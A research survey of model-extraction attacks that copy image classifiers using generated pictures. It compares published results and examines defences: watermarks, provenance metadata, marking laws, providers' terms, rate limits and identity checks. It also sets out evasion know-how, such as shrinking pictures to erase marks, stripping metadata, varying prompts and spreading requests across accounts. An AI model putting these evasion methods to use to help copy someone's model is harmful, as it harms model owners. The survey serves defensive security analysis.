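On CIFAR-100, Shi and colleagues' substitute rose from 45.5% with no queries to 60.5% with 150,000 hard labels, a gain far too large to be chance. One likely reason is that prompts are less reliable for a hundred classes than for ten. When Shipard and colleagues used bare class names as prompts, "apple" sometimes produced the company's logo, "beetle" produced Volkswagens, and "ray" produced sunbeams and men. A target that recognises the fruit and the insect can correct such labels.

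But the paper's own test of pre-training makes it unclear how much of the fifteen points came from the answers. A substitute trained on the same number of answers *without* pre-training reached only 43.4%, slightly less than the no-query substitute. If the answers were so much better than the prompts' labels, the substitute trained on them alone would probably have scored higher. It may have lost because the second stage of training was too short for a network starting from scratch. Or some of the fifteen points may have come from the extra training itself, in which case the attacker could have gained them by training longer on the prompts' labels. Shi and colleagues don't report testing this.

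In an appendix, Zhuang and colleagues directly compare copies trained with and without the target's labels. They made the pictures with DA-Fusion, which learns a prompt from one real picture per class. Without the target's labels, each picture kept the label of the class it was meant to show. Both versions had 500 pictures per class.

| Dataset | Intended labels | Target's labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
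| EuroSAT (satellite pictures) | 29.9% | 59.0% | 29.1 points |
| DomainNet (mixed styles) | 17.9% | 28.4% | 10.5 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.9% | 26.7% | 7.8 points |
| PASCAL VOC (photographs) | 10.7% | 16.4% | 5.7 points |

The target's labels helped on all four datasets and nearly doubled the score on EuroSAT's satellite pictures. DA-Fusion had trouble with EuroSAT's blurry examples and often produced random blocks of colour. An intended label such as "River" is nearly useless for a block of colour, but the target's label at least shows how the target classifies it.

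How much the target's answers add seems to depend largely on how often they differ from the labels the attacker already has. For satellite pictures made from readable prompts, the target gave the intended label only 41% of the time, compared with about 90% for everyday classes. The sceptical argument is therefore strongest for everyday classes such as lorries and cats, and much weaker for specialised targets. However, generated pictures have also made poor copies of those specialised targets.

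Soft labels are another exception. With the same 5,000 queries, they raised the CIFAR-10 substitute from 81.5% to 88.8%, which is higher than its result with 200,000 hard labels. On CIFAR-100 they added almost 12 points. Zhuang and colleagues also found that soft labels improved their copies on all four datasets when the pictures were the same.

Shafran and colleagues found that full scores, top answers and correct labels work equally well when the attacker has real training photographs, so the two results may not conflict. When their attacker had only 1% of the photographs and filled the rest of the budget with random noise, full scores raised accuracy from 26.4% to 47.2%. With 10% of the photographs, the gain was only 1.3 points. Scores apparently help most when the pictures are unlike the target's own data, so they may help with generated pictures, which are somewhere between photographs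 and noise. An attacker can use this only if the target returns scores along with its labels.

### The target's mistakes

A more basic objection to judging the copy by accuracy is that accuracy doesn't measure whether it makes the same mistakes as the target. *Examining the Threat Landscape* (2025) defines the attacker's aim as matching the target's *predictions*, which include its mistakes. Someone preparing a transfer attack wants the copy to share those mistakes, but a classifier trained only on the prompts' labels has no way to learn them. Shafran and colleagues explicitly exclude attacks that aim for close agreement with the target, so their results don't answer this objection.

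I think the objection is right in principle, but there is only weak evidence that copies pick up the target's mistakes. Oliynyk and colleagues trained copies on 45,000 real photographs, using the same network designs as the targets. The copies reproduced 95% to 98% of the targets' correct answers but only 21% to 51% of their wrong ones.

The same paper gives enough figures to work this out for generated pictures. Write J for the share of test photographs that both models classify correctly, F for their agreement and A for the target's accuracy. The share of the target's mistakes that the copy reproduces is

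(F − J) / (1 − A).

One target was correct on 93.61% of inputs and wrong on 6.39%. After 5,000 queries, the copy gave the same answer as the target on 69.52% of inputs, and both were correct on 67.30%. They therefore gave the same wrong answer on 2.22% of inputs, which means the copy reproduced about 35% of the target's mistakes. Across all three targets, this share stayed between 31% and 38%, and increasing the number of queries from 1,000 to 45,000 raised it by about six points at most.

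If the copies were learning the targets' mistakes from the answers, 45 times as many answers should have made more difference. Some shared mistakes would be expected anyway, because two classifiers trained separately may both mistake the same blurry cat for a dog. An overlap of a third may be roughly normal for any two CIFAR-10 classifiers, but nobody can tell from these figures, because the paper doesn't include a copy trained without the target.

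Evidence from transfer attacks supports the objection somewhat better. As Shi and colleagues raised the query budget, the success rate of their transfer attack rose far more than the substitute's accuracy did. The substitute may therefore learn something from the target's answers that helps an attacker but barely improves its accuracy.

### Why 5,000 queries give 27% in one paper and 81% in another

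All these subtractions depend on reliable scores, but the published scores differ widely. For CIFAR-10 with 5,000 hard labels and pictures made from class names, Zhuang and colleagues report 27.4% and Shi and colleagues 81.5%. The table adds the closest results from the other studies.

| Experiment | Earlier training of the copy | Pictures labelled by the target | Score on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
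| Zhuang and colleagues, class names | None | 5,000 | 27.4% |
| Oliynyk and colleagues, small network | None | 5,000 | 35–41% (agreement) |
| Shi and colleagues, no pre-training | None | 5,000 | 47.9% |
| Shipard and colleagues, plain prompts | None | 0 | 60.5% |
| Oliynyk and colleagues, larger network | ImageNet photographs | 5,000 | 69–72% |
| Shi and colleagues, full method | 200,000 generated pictures | 5,000 | 81.5% |

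Earlier training explains much of the difference. Shi and colleagues used 200,000 pictures in all, forty times as many as Zhuang and colleagues, who trained for 50 passes over 5,000 pictures. Counting repeats, those 50 passes total 250,000 pictures, equal to only one and a quarter passes over the larger set.

But without pre-training, the two experiments are nearly the same as described, and 47.9% is still 20 points above 27.4%. More pictures don't necessarily help, either. When Zhuang and colleagues also ran Hondru and Ionescu's method, which generates 50,000 pictures and infers labels for those it doesn't send to the target, it scored 27.1%. Shipard and colleagues got 60.5% from a plain set of about 50,000 pictures with no target.

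The training recipes differ too. Zhuang and colleagues started with a learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) of 0.01 and didn't tune it, while Shi and colleagues started at 0.1. But a poor recipe should also hurt copies trained on real photographs. With 5,000 real photographs, Zhuang and colleagues got 76.7%, close to the 79.2% that Shafran and colleagues got with soft labels.

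That suggests the difference comes from the pictures. Zhuang and colleagues used a guidance scale of 9, which makes the generator follow the prompt very closely and tends to make pictures alike. Shipard and colleagues gained 12 points on CIFAR-10 just by varying that setting between 1 and 5, and three more by shrinking the pictures to thumbnails in a better way. Differences like these could plausibly add up to 20 points, but no one has tested this by swapping the two sets of pictures. It is also unclear why 50,000 pictures did no better than 5,000 in the same team's experiments.

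In their guidelines for such experiments, Oliynyk and colleagues ask researchers to state what data the attacker has and whether any of the models had earlier training. Without those details, a reader who knew only the number of queries would think the table's 27.4% and 81.5% measured the same thing.

### An experiment that would settle it

A researcher could find out what the target's answers add by training three copies that differ only in their labels. Each copy would start from the same network, use the same generated pictures and train for the same number of steps. One would use the prompts' labels, another the target's hard labels, and the third its soft labels. If the method includes pre-training, the prompt-label copy would also need to go through the second stage of training. Otherwise, a gain from the extra training could be mistaken for a gain from the target's answers.

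The researcher would then test all the copies on real photographs and report each copy's accuracy, its agreement with the target, and the share of the target's mistakes it reproduces. Real photographs are essential because a copy can score much higher on generated pictures. One copy made by Oliynyk and colleagues scored 95.7% on generated pictures and 69.4% on photographs.

Another useful test would be to train a second copy on the answers of an unrelated classifier that is as accurate as the target. This would separate the effect of copying from the improvement that any good source of labels might bring. If the copy trained on the target's answers agrees with the target clearly more often than the second copy does, it has learned something particular to the target. If both agree with the target equally often, the other classifier's labels worked just as well.

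Shi and colleagues already have the pictures and the targets, and each run of their second stage takes only minutes.

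## Marking generated images so that attack data can be recognised

If every picture from an image generator carried a hidden mark, the owner of the bird-identification service could look for that mark in the pictures customers send. An account that sent ten thousand marked pictures would stand out, even though each picture looks harmless. Several large providers already mark their pictures for other reasons, so the owner would need only a detector.

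A mark might also help after an attack. If training on marked pictures leaves a trace in the substitute model, an investigator could examine a rival's bird classifier and tell whether it was trained on a particular generator's pictures. This is much harder than checking queries, because the investigator has only the finished model. A mark that a detector easily finds in a picture may leave no trace in a model trained on that picture.

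### How a provider adds a watermark

Google DeepMind's SynthID is the best-documented watermark in large-scale use. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes its two neural networks. An encoder makes small changes to the pixels of a finished picture, and a decoder checks whether a picture contains those changes. Because the encoder works on finished pictures, a provider can use it with any generator.

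The developers train the two networks together. Write x for a picture, f for the encoder, g for the decoder and τ for a random edit, such as cropping or compression. Training makes the average of

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1)

as small as possible, where ℓ is a penalty for a wrong answer. The first term penalises the decoder for missing a mark, and the second penalises it for finding one in an unmarked picture. The encoder must also keep the marked picture within a set distance of the original, so that people can't see the difference. Larger changes would survive more editing, but people would start to notice them.

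Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, the version of SynthID that Google offers to partners, on 10,000 photographs and 30 kinds of edit. They set the detector to flag 0.1% of unmarked pictures by mistake. It detected 99.98% of the marks when the strength of each edit was random, and 99.72% when every edit was at its strongest. The best competing method detected 83.37% at the strongest settings.

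*The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) builds the mark into the generator instead. Many generators work on a compressed version of the picture and turn it into pixels only in the last stage. The method first trains an extractor that reads a 48-bit message from a picture, then adjusts the generator's last stage until every picture it makes contains a chosen message. This adjustment takes about a minute on one graphics processor. A developer can release a generator with the mark already built in, but that doesn't affect anyone who uses a different open-weights generator.

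### How many bits have to match

The extractor reads 48 bits from any picture, including an ordinary photograph. For a photograph, each bit is like a coin flip and has an even chance of matching the provider's message, so about 24 will match by luck. The provider therefore has to decide how many matches to require. The chance that at least 40 match by luck is

Σ C(48, i) / 2⁴⁸, with i running from 40 to 48,

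where C(48, i) is the number of ways to choose which i bits match. The sum of these numbers is 465,174,935, and 2⁴⁸ is about 281 trillion, so the chance is about 1.7 in a million. An owner who checked a million real photographs a day would get one or two false matches.

Fernandez and colleagues required 41 bits to match, to keep false matches to at most one in a million. A provider can also give each user a different message, to trace a picture to the person who requested it. But with 1,000 users, a photograph could match any of 1,000 messages by chance, so the requirement rises to 44 bits. With 100,000 users, it rises to 46.

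Stricter requirements also reject more marked pictures. When Fernandez and colleagues shrank pictures to 70% of their area, the extractor still read 91% of the bits correctly. The last column of the table shows how many of those pictures would pass if each bit independently had a 9% chance of error.

| Matching bits required | Chance of a match by luck | Marked pictures that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.7 in a million | 97% |
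| 41 | 0.3 in a million | 94% |
| 44 | 0.8 in a billion | 56% |
| 46 | 4 in a trillion | 18% |

After a mild edit to a picture, the owner of a target model could still learn that it came from a particular provider's generator, but the provider often couldn't tell which of its 100,000 users had requested it. Identifying the user would be easier with several thousand pictures from the same account, since only some of them would need to be traceable to it.

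### Signed records stay behind in the file

Some providers also attach a signed record of where a picture came from, using a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). The signature lets software check whether anyone has altered the record.

The signed metadata record is stored in the image file, separately from the pixels. A program that prepares pictures for a classifier usually reads the pixels, shrinks the picture, and then saves a new file or sends the colour values directly, leaving the record in the old file. The signature can't help the target's owner then, because it can show that a record was altered but not that one was removed. Many real photographs have no record either, so a missing record doesn't show that an image was generated. Gowal and colleagues note that metadata is often lost by accident, so an attacker may remove the record without trying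 to hide anything.

### Thumbnails erase most marks

A watermark is in the pixels, so it travels with the picture, but it must survive shrinking. Shi and colleagues shrank their pictures from 512 pixels a side to 32 for CIFAR-10. Classifiers of larger photographs often take pictures around 256 pixels a side.

Shrinking an image from 512 to 32 pixels a side turns each block of 256 pixels into a single pixel. If a mark randomly raises or lowers each colour value by two steps out of 255, averaging over a block mostly cancels those changes, leaving a change of about an eighth of a step. Rounding to whole numbers then removes most of what remains.

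In *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models*, Meintz, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) shrank 200 generated pictures, enlarged them back to 512 pixels, and ran the watermark detectors. After shrinking to 32 pixels, the detectors could still find only the Tree-Ring watermark, and had lost Stable Signature and two others.

Tree-Ring hides a pattern of rings in the random noise the generator starts from, so the mark affects the broad structure of the picture as well as its fine detail. The detector finds the mark by running the generator's steps backwards to estimate the starting noise. This takes far more computation than reading a mark from the pixels, which is a drawback for a model owner who wants to check every query.

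Marks seem more likely to survive at 256 pixels, though the evidence is less direct. That size keeps only a quarter of the area, compared with 70% in the Stable Signature test. But several of the marks that Gowal and colleagues compared with SynthID-O are designed for pictures 256 pixels a side. Their detectors presumably shrank the 512-pixel test pictures to that size before reading them, and they found at least 99.95% of the marks when nobody had edited the pictures further.

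Marks also survive shrinking better when developers train the extractor on shrunken pictures. In a smaller experiment by Fernandez and colleagues, an extractor trained without them read only 48% of the bits correctly from pictures shrunk to 70% of their area, no better than guessing, while one trained with them read 91%.

SynthID-O's results don't show whether the watermark survives when an image is shrunk to a thumbnail. Gowal and colleagues chose edits that leave a picture looking reasonably good, and shrinking it to 32 pixels probably doesn't. That loss of quality doesn't matter to an attacker whose target is a CIFAR-10 model, because the model uses images of that size.

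A commercial service usually accepts full-size photographs and shrinks them itself, so its owner should run the detector on the uploaded file before shrinking it. An attacker who sends the generator's pictures unchanged will send the marks too. But attackers can remove marks deliberately. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make removal difficult and expensive.

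### A weak detector can still expose an account

An owner can spot a suspicious account even if the mark survives in only a small share of its pictures. Suppose the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked pictures. A customer who sends 5,000 real photographs will produce about five matches. An attacker who sends 5,000 generated pictures will produce about 105, even if the mark survives in only one in fifty. This doesn't work if processing the pictures destroys the mark completely, as shrinking them to 32 pixels does to Stable Signature.

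A high rate of matches is a reason to look at an account more closely, but it doesn't prove that the customer is copying the model, because honest customers also send generated pictures. A stock-image site might use the bird service to tag thousands of generated birds, and its account would look much like the attacker's. Marked pictures are also common, since Google had marked more than 100 billion images and videos by May 2026, according to *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026).

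The absence of matches proves even less, because the public SynthID detector finds no mark if an attacker uses a generator without SynthID. *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) reports that the detector recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and the South Korean company Kakao, and that Apple's are due to follow.

### Who can run the detector

Google opened the SynthID detector to the public in early October 2026. Anyone who signs in can upload a picture and learn whether it contains a detectable mark. But as Rijo reports, Google sets daily limits and bans bulk checking by software, so a company can't use the site to check every picture its customers send.

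In May 2026, Google launched a content-detection service on Google Cloud that companies can call from their own software. It accepts ordinary image files and, according to the technology site InfoQ (2026), analyses pixel-level artefacts and noise patterns. Google suggests using it for tasks such as sorting feeds and preventing insurance fraud. Checking queries is much more like these tasks than like uploading pictures by hand. OpenAI now puts SynthID in pictures from ChatGPT and from its service for developers, and has its own checking tool, according to the broadcasters' association EBU.

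Checking every picture may still cost too much. At the prices Zhao and colleagues found, a check that cost a tenth of a cent would use up most or all of what the customer pays for a query. But the owner can check a sample instead. If the owner checks 50 of an account's 5,000 pictures, an attacker whose pictures still carry intact marks will produce about 50 matches, while an honest customer with real photographs will usually produce none. The owner must also be allowed to pass customers' pictures to another company, which may rule this out for a medical service.

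The provider has a good reason to limit checking, because the detector is a model that people can query. Gowal and colleagues list model extraction among the attacks they have to defend against. Someone who copied the detector could use the copy to learn how to remove or forge marks. Opening the detector to every company that wants to protect a classifier would give more people the chance to attack it.

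### Marks that a classifier can inherit

Looking for traces in a suspect model requires a different kind of mark. *Radioactive data* (Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues, 2020) presents one for checking whether a classifier was trained on someone's pictures. The marked pictures are called radioactive because the mark, like a radioactive tracer, remains detectable after training.

A typical classifier turns a picture into a long list of numbers, called features, compares them with a list of weights for each class, and picks the class that matches best. To mark the pictures, Sablayrolles and colleagues choose a random direction, u, for each class, and change the pixels of each picture slightly so that its features move in its class's direction. A classifier trained on those pictures tends to learn weights, w, for each class that are shifted in the same direction.

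To test a suspect model, the investigator measures the cosine similarity between u and w, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. If the model never trained on the marked pictures, u is random as far as w is concerned. With d features, the similarity then averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1/√d. For 512 features that is about 0.044, so a similarity of 0.2 would be more than four standard deviations from what luck would normally give. The investigator then combines the results for all the classes. (A new model organises its features differently from the one used to make the marks, so the investigator first has to work out how the two sets of features correspond.)

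This worked on ImageNet even when only 2% of the training pictures were marked. For three network designs, all different from the one used to make the marks, the chance of getting such a strong result by luck was between about 1 in 30,000 and 1 in 2 trillion. The marks had little effect on accuracy.

That test requires the suspect model's weights, which a rival is unlikely to hand over. An investigator who can see only the model's scores can check whether the model does better on marked pictures than on unmarked ones. Sablayrolles and colleagues found that this check worked when at least 20% of the training pictures carried marks.

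The investigator can also train a copy of the suspect model on the scores it outputs and examine the copy's weights, which amounts to model extraction. When 2% of the suspect model's training pictures were marked, the copy gave a result that would occur by chance less than one time in a thousand.

An extraction attack should make some of this easier. If the attacker gets every training picture from one generator, the marked share could be 100% instead of 2%. But the marks depend on the class. A provider would need one direction for pictures of cats and another for pictures of lorries, and would have to choose them without knowing which classes the attacker planned to use. The prompt often names the subject, so this might be possible for everyday things, but it is very different from how SynthID works.

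A classifier is unlikely to learn an ordinary watermark, because a mark that appears on every picture doesn't help it tell a cat from a lorry. Sablayrolles and colleagues conclude from theory, without testing it, that regular watermarking "leaves no exploitable trace after training". A substitute trained only on marked pictures might still be slightly more confident about marked pictures than unmarked ones, and an investigator could look for that difference with the same score-based test.

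Even a clear trace would show only that the suspect model had trained on a generator's pictures, not whether the labels came from the target model or from the prompts. To establish copying, the target model's owner would also need evidence of where the labels came from, perhaps from its own records of the queries.

### Watermarks that pass into other generators

Most later research is about whether a watermark passes from one image generator to another trained on its pictures. The new generator also produces pictures, so an investigator can run the original detector on them. The table shows how often detectors found the mark in the new generator's pictures. The detectors were set to flag 1% of unmarked pictures by mistake, so a result of 1% is no better than guessing.

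| Mark | Source of the marked pictures | Newly trained generator | Marks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Signature | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | The same design | 1% |
| Tree-Ring | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | The same design | 1% |
| Tree-Ring | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | One that works directly on 32-pixel pictures | 80.4% |
| WIAR | Generators that build pictures piece by piece | The same designs | 29–38% |
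| SERUM | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | Stable Diffusion 1.4, all parameters retrained | 77.1% |
| SERUM | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SANA, all parameters retrained | 96.8% |

The first four rows come from Meintz and colleagues. They found that generators like Stable Diffusion, which work on compressed pictures, didn't inherit any of the existing marks they tried. In one case, compression removed the mark before training began. In the others, the mark survived compression but disappeared when the generator learned to remove noise from the compressed pictures. Even training 800 times on a single marked picture didn't make the generator inherit the mark.

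Newer marks do better. *SERUM* (2026), the source of the last two rows, claims to be the first to show that marks in a diffusion model's pictures can pass into models trained on those pictures. That claim seems too broad, since Meintz and colleagues had already reported the Tree-Ring result of 80.4%. *BitMark* (2025) also reports that other generators pick up its mark, and attributes this to small changes throughout the picture, in both fine details and larger features. *HMARK* (2025) favours marks that change a picture's content in a consistent way, arguing that a generator has to learn content but can ignore faint patterns in the pixels.

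*Training Data Attribution* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) considers a case where there is no inherited watermark to look for. Someone collects a commercial generator's pictures and uses them to train another text-to-image model, and the generator's owner still has to decide whether a suspect model learned from those pictures. The paper points out that the suspect model may not have been trained on them, so a method that detects every model that was is of little use if it also flags models trained on similar photographs.

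These results, including SERUM's 96.8%, probably don't carry over to model extraction, such as training a substitute bird classifier. A mark can show up in a generator's output because the generator learns to reproduce what is in its training pictures. A classifier learns to tell classes apart and returns a label, so there is no picture to check for a mark.

Meintz and colleagues tested only generators. Sablayrolles and colleagues tested classifiers, including copies trained on another classifier's scores, but they put their specially made marks in real photographs that the original classifier had trained on. Neither team ran the test that matters here, which is to train a substitute classifier on a target's answers to watermarked generated pictures. Researchers could do this fairly easily by repeating an existing extraction attack with and without the marks.

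### What the marking laws require

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of image generators to mark their output in a machine-readable format. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), the rule applies from 2 August 2026 to systems that come onto the market on or after that day, and older systems have until 2 December 2026 to comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

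The European Commission published a code of practice in June 2026 to help companies comply with transparency rules for AI content. According to Reed Smith, one part covers how providers mark and detect generated content, and the other covers the labelling of deepfakes and some generated text. The code is voluntary, and Google announced in July that it was signing. The rules' stated aim is to help people identify AI content and to reduce deception (SCL, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026).

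California's AI Transparency Act was due to take effect on 2 August 2026, under a 2025 amendment. It requires providers of generators with more than a million monthly users to put a hidden disclosure in each picture and offer the public a free detection tool. Other software must be able to use the tool, which could help the owner of a target model recognise attack data, although providers may set reasonable limits for security.

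China's labelling rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025, require visible labels on some generated content and a hidden label in the file's metadata. They encourage watermarks in the content itself but don't require them, so a provider can meet the hidden-label requirement with metadata alone, which is lost when someone sends only the pixels.

All three are disclosure laws. They may help the owner of a target model by making marks and detectors more common, but they were written for pictures that people look at. In an extraction attack, perhaps only the attacker sees the pictures, and nobody is misled when a classifier labels a generated picture of a lorry "lorry".

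## Terms of service, account monitoring and the law

A watermark is only useful after the images have left the generator. The company that hosts the generator could act sooner because it has the customer's account details, receives every prompt and can refuse to generate more images. There are also far fewer image services than classifiers, so one company's rule could protect thousands of classifier owners who have never heard of model extraction.

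Terms of service, account monitoring and the law only work against an attack if it breaks an enforceable rule and the attacker needs the service. One test case is a customer who makes 200,000 ordinary pictures, as Shi and colleagues did, and uses them to copy a third party's classifier.

### What OpenAI's customers agree to

Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement for businesses and developers, customers may not "engage in model extraction or stealing attacks". This ban covers only OpenAI's own services and the systems behind them, so it doesn't apply to someone who uses OpenAI's pictures to copy the bird-identification service.

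Customers also may not use output to develop "artificial intelligence models that compete with OpenAI's products and services". The terms make an exception for models mainly intended to "categorize, classify, or organize data", as long as those models are "not distributed or made commercially available to third parties". A bird classifier hardly competes with OpenAI. A lawyer could argue otherwise, since OpenAI sells general-purpose models that can identify birds in photographs, but the exception largely answers that argument if the classifier is kept private.

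The exception protects anyone who keeps the copy private, whether to stop paying the bird service or to prepare a transfer attack. Selling the copy forfeits that protection, but the seller breaks the rule only if the copy competes with OpenAI. The rule is therefore least effective against a person who wants to study a content filter privately and then fool it.

Another clause forbids using the service or its output in a way that violates the law or third parties' rights. This would cover the attack if copying the classifier violates its owner's rights, but the owner and the attacker would dispute whether it does.

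OpenAI's power to suspend accounts covers this case better. The company can suspend a customer who hasn't broken any rule if that is necessary to prevent a "Security Emergency", which includes any use that could reasonably result in a security risk or infringe someone else's rights. But it has no duty to do so, and it would need some reason to suspect the customer.

OpenAI's more recent *Service terms*, updated on 13 November 2026, add rules for particular features. The section on images mostly protects people. Customers may not use the image features to identify someone, infer private information or copy a person's likeness without consent. The section does not restrict making a dataset or training a classifier.

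Whether collecting pictures with a script breaks the terms can depend on the type of account. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover consumers, prohibit "Automatically or programmatically extracting data or Output". A script that collected 200,000 pictures through a consumer account would break that rule whatever the pictures were for. Developers, however, normally use the service by requesting pictures with a script.

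### Other services and open-weights licences

Other companies have set different limits, and they revise their terms often. In versions in force in 2024 or 2025, Google told developers not to use its Gemini service to build competing models, which leaves it similarly unclear whether the bird classifier was allowed. Midjourney banned automated tools, so an attacker who scripted the requests would have broken its terms, whatever the purpose.

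Adobe prohibited customers from using the output of its generative features to train any machine-learning system. This rule covered the test case, but it also applied to a birdwatching club that wanted to train its own classifier without copying anyone.

Licences for open weights were mostly looser. The licence for early versions of Stable Diffusion banned uses such as defamation and exploiting children but didn't mention competing models, and the developers claimed no rights in the pictures it generated. Stability AI's later community licence barred people from using the output to build other foundational generative models, but this doesn't cover a bird classifier. Black Forest Labs banned training competing models on the output of FLUX.1 dev, but it released FLUX.2 klein 4B under Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence that doesn't restrict use.

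A hosted service could close the gap by adding one sentence to its terms that forbids customers from using its images to copy anyone's model without the owner's permission. Unlike Adobe's rule, this would not restrict honest dataset makers. The service would still have to identify which customers were breaking the rule.

### Ten prompts, 20,000 times each

A provider could detect the simplest version of the attack by counting repeated prompts, even though each prompt is harmless. Shi and colleagues used one stock prompt per class, so generating 200,000 pictures for CIFAR-10 requires about 20,000 from each of ten prompts. Few other users would need that many pictures of one subject.

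An attacker can avoid this by having a language model vary the prompts. Attackers may have reason to do so anyway, since varied prompts made a better copy in the *StolenLoRA* experiments. The account of someone copying the indoor-scene classifier would then be full of different kitchens and libraries, as a furniture company's might be.

The larger problem is that the rest of the attack happens elsewhere, so the provider doesn't see the queries to the target model, the answers or the training. At most, it can recognise that a customer is making a labelled dataset, which many people do lawfully. Shipard and colleagues did so for research, as did Adamkiewicz and colleagues, and neither group copied anyone's model. OpenAI wrote an exception for classifiers, so it evidently expects customers to train them.

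Suppose 1,000 of a provider's customers are making large labelled datasets, and ten of them are copying someone's model. A perfect detector of dataset-making would flag all 1,000, including the 990 honest ones. The provider could ask each customer what the pictures were for, but an attacker could truthfully reply "training a bird classifier".

### Volume limits and identity checks

A provider could instead limit how many pictures each account can make, without trying to guess their purpose. The table shows how long four published attacks would take under an illustrative limit of 1,000 pictures a day.

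| Attack | Generated pictures | Days with one account |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 200,000 | 200 |
| *StolenLoRA*, basic version | 10,000 | 10 |
| Zhuang and colleagues, ten classes | 5,000 | 5 |
| Ye and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 2.5 |

The limit would seriously slow only the attack by Shi and colleagues. That would still be useful, because that attack made one of the best copies and depended on having so many pictures. But an attacker with 20 accounts could finish in ten days, or spread the work over several companies as well.

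Generation speed already limited, in effect, how many pictures Ye and colleagues could make. They used a free version of Stable Diffusion XL and needed about ten hours to make 2,500 pictures, or roughly 14 seconds each. At that speed, 200,000 pictures would take 33 days. They designed an attack that needed fewer pictures and made noisy variants of them, which would not appear in any image service's records.

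The limit would burden honest customers too. A shop that wanted 50,000 product pictures would have to wait 50 days or ask for an exemption, which someone would have to review. The provider would also turn away its biggest orders to protect companies that aren't its customers.

Identity checks make it harder to get round a limit by opening more accounts. OpenAI requires accurate account information and forbids customers from sharing logins, reselling access or trading the keys that software uses to reach the service. In 2025 it also began asking organisations to verify themselves with a government ID before using some of its models, including an image generator.

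An identity check makes each additional account harder to open and identifies someone who can be named in court, but the provider still does not learn what the pictures are for. An established competitor, the kind of attacker Zhuang and colleagues have in mind, would pass easily, while a student without an accepted document might fail.

### Telling the target's owner

Evidence of an attack is split between the image generator's provider and the target model's owner. For example, the provider may have a record of someone making bird pictures, while the owner has a record of someone asking the target model to identify the birds. If the two companies compared records, they could tell an attacker from a customer who only wanted pictures.

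Customers' prompts and pictures can reveal secrets, such as a product that a company hasn't announced. OpenAI's agreement treats them as confidential. OpenAI may use them to prevent abuse and enforce its policies, but it can share information about them to protect a third party only if it has suspended or terminated the customer's access and the information relates to prompts or pictures that violated the agreement's listed restrictions.

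Under those conditions, OpenAI could suspend an account because it suspected a security risk, but the clause on sharing wouldn't apply if the customer was building a private classifier and hadn't broken any of the restrictions. The bird service might never hear about the suspension. It could still ask a court to order disclosure, but only if it knew enough to make the request.

It would probably be safer for the owner to start the inquiry. An owner who already suspected an account could send the provider a few dozen of that account's pictures and ask whether its generator had made them and whether the same customer had requested them all. The provider would need to search only for those pictures and could answer without handing over anyone's prompts. This works only if the provider keeps some record of what it made and the attacker hasn't shrunk the pictures beyond recognition. The provider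 would also have to stop owners from using the procedure to fish for information about rivals.

### The attacks don't need a hosted service

All of this assumes that the attacker uses a service that checks who its customers are. The main studies used open-weight generators, so anyone could repeat them without such a service.

| Study | Generator | How the researchers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Stable Diffusion | Through online services, which they don't name |
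| Ye and colleagues | Stable Diffusion XL | Through a free version |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Stable Diffusion 2 | In experiments on one graphics processor |

Zhuang and colleagues also describe two earlier attacks, by Hondru and Ionescu and by Shao and colleagues, as using open-source generators.

Shi and colleagues present their attack as a misuse of online services and name OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and Google's Imagen as generators an attacker could use, but they tested neither. If every online service had refused them, they could have downloaded Stable Diffusion and made much the same pictures. We can therefore learn little from their experiments about what an attacker would lose if only the closed services introduced controls.

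Some attacks work better with open weights. DA-Fusion, which Zhuang and colleagues adapted for comparison, uses the generator's parameters to learn a prompt as a set of numbers. A service that accepts only written prompts doesn't allow this. With open weights, the attacker can also fix the random starting noise or change how closely the generator follows the prompt, controls that many hosted services hide.

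Defenders of provider controls can reply that a closed generator may be easier to use, or may draw unusual subjects better. Ease of use is less of an advantage than it was, because companies such as Cloudflare host open-weights generators and sell their pictures cheaply, so an attacker who doesn't want to run a model needn't go to OpenAI or Google.

There is little evidence on how a generator's quality affects the attack. When Ye and colleagues switched from Stable Diffusion XL to Openjourney, another open-weights generator, the accuracy of their copied CIFAR-10 model fell only from 82.6% to 81.8%. That suggests the choice of generator matters little for CIFAR-10 categories such as cats and lorries, but both generators belong to the Stable Diffusion family. Experiments by Adamkiewicz and colleagues suggest that a more impressive generator isn't necessarily better for an attacker.

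A better test would use a subject that open generators draw badly, such as retinas or tissue under a microscope. Researchers could run the same attack with a closed generator and an open one, using the same prompts and query budget. If the attack produced a much better copy of the target model with the closed generator, controls on that generator would protect specialised targets even though open weights exist. None of these studies made that comparison.

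### What happens when a site bans a model

People usually get open weights from model hubs, which are websites for sharing models, so hubs could in principle do some of the provider's job. Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, studied how well hubs enforce their existing rules. Across eight hubs, they found 23,947 image models advertised for uses that hubs prohibit or restrict. Most were small add-ons that adapt a larger generator, and about three-quarters were for sexual content.

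The study sorted the rules of seven hubs into ten categories, including violence, deepfakes, self-harm and spam. None is about making data to attack other models. The nearest match is infringement of intellectual property, which all seven hubs restrict, but the study's examples are mainly models for drawing characters that someone else owns. An attacker copying a bird classifier can use plain Stable Diffusion instead of a special model with a suspicious name.

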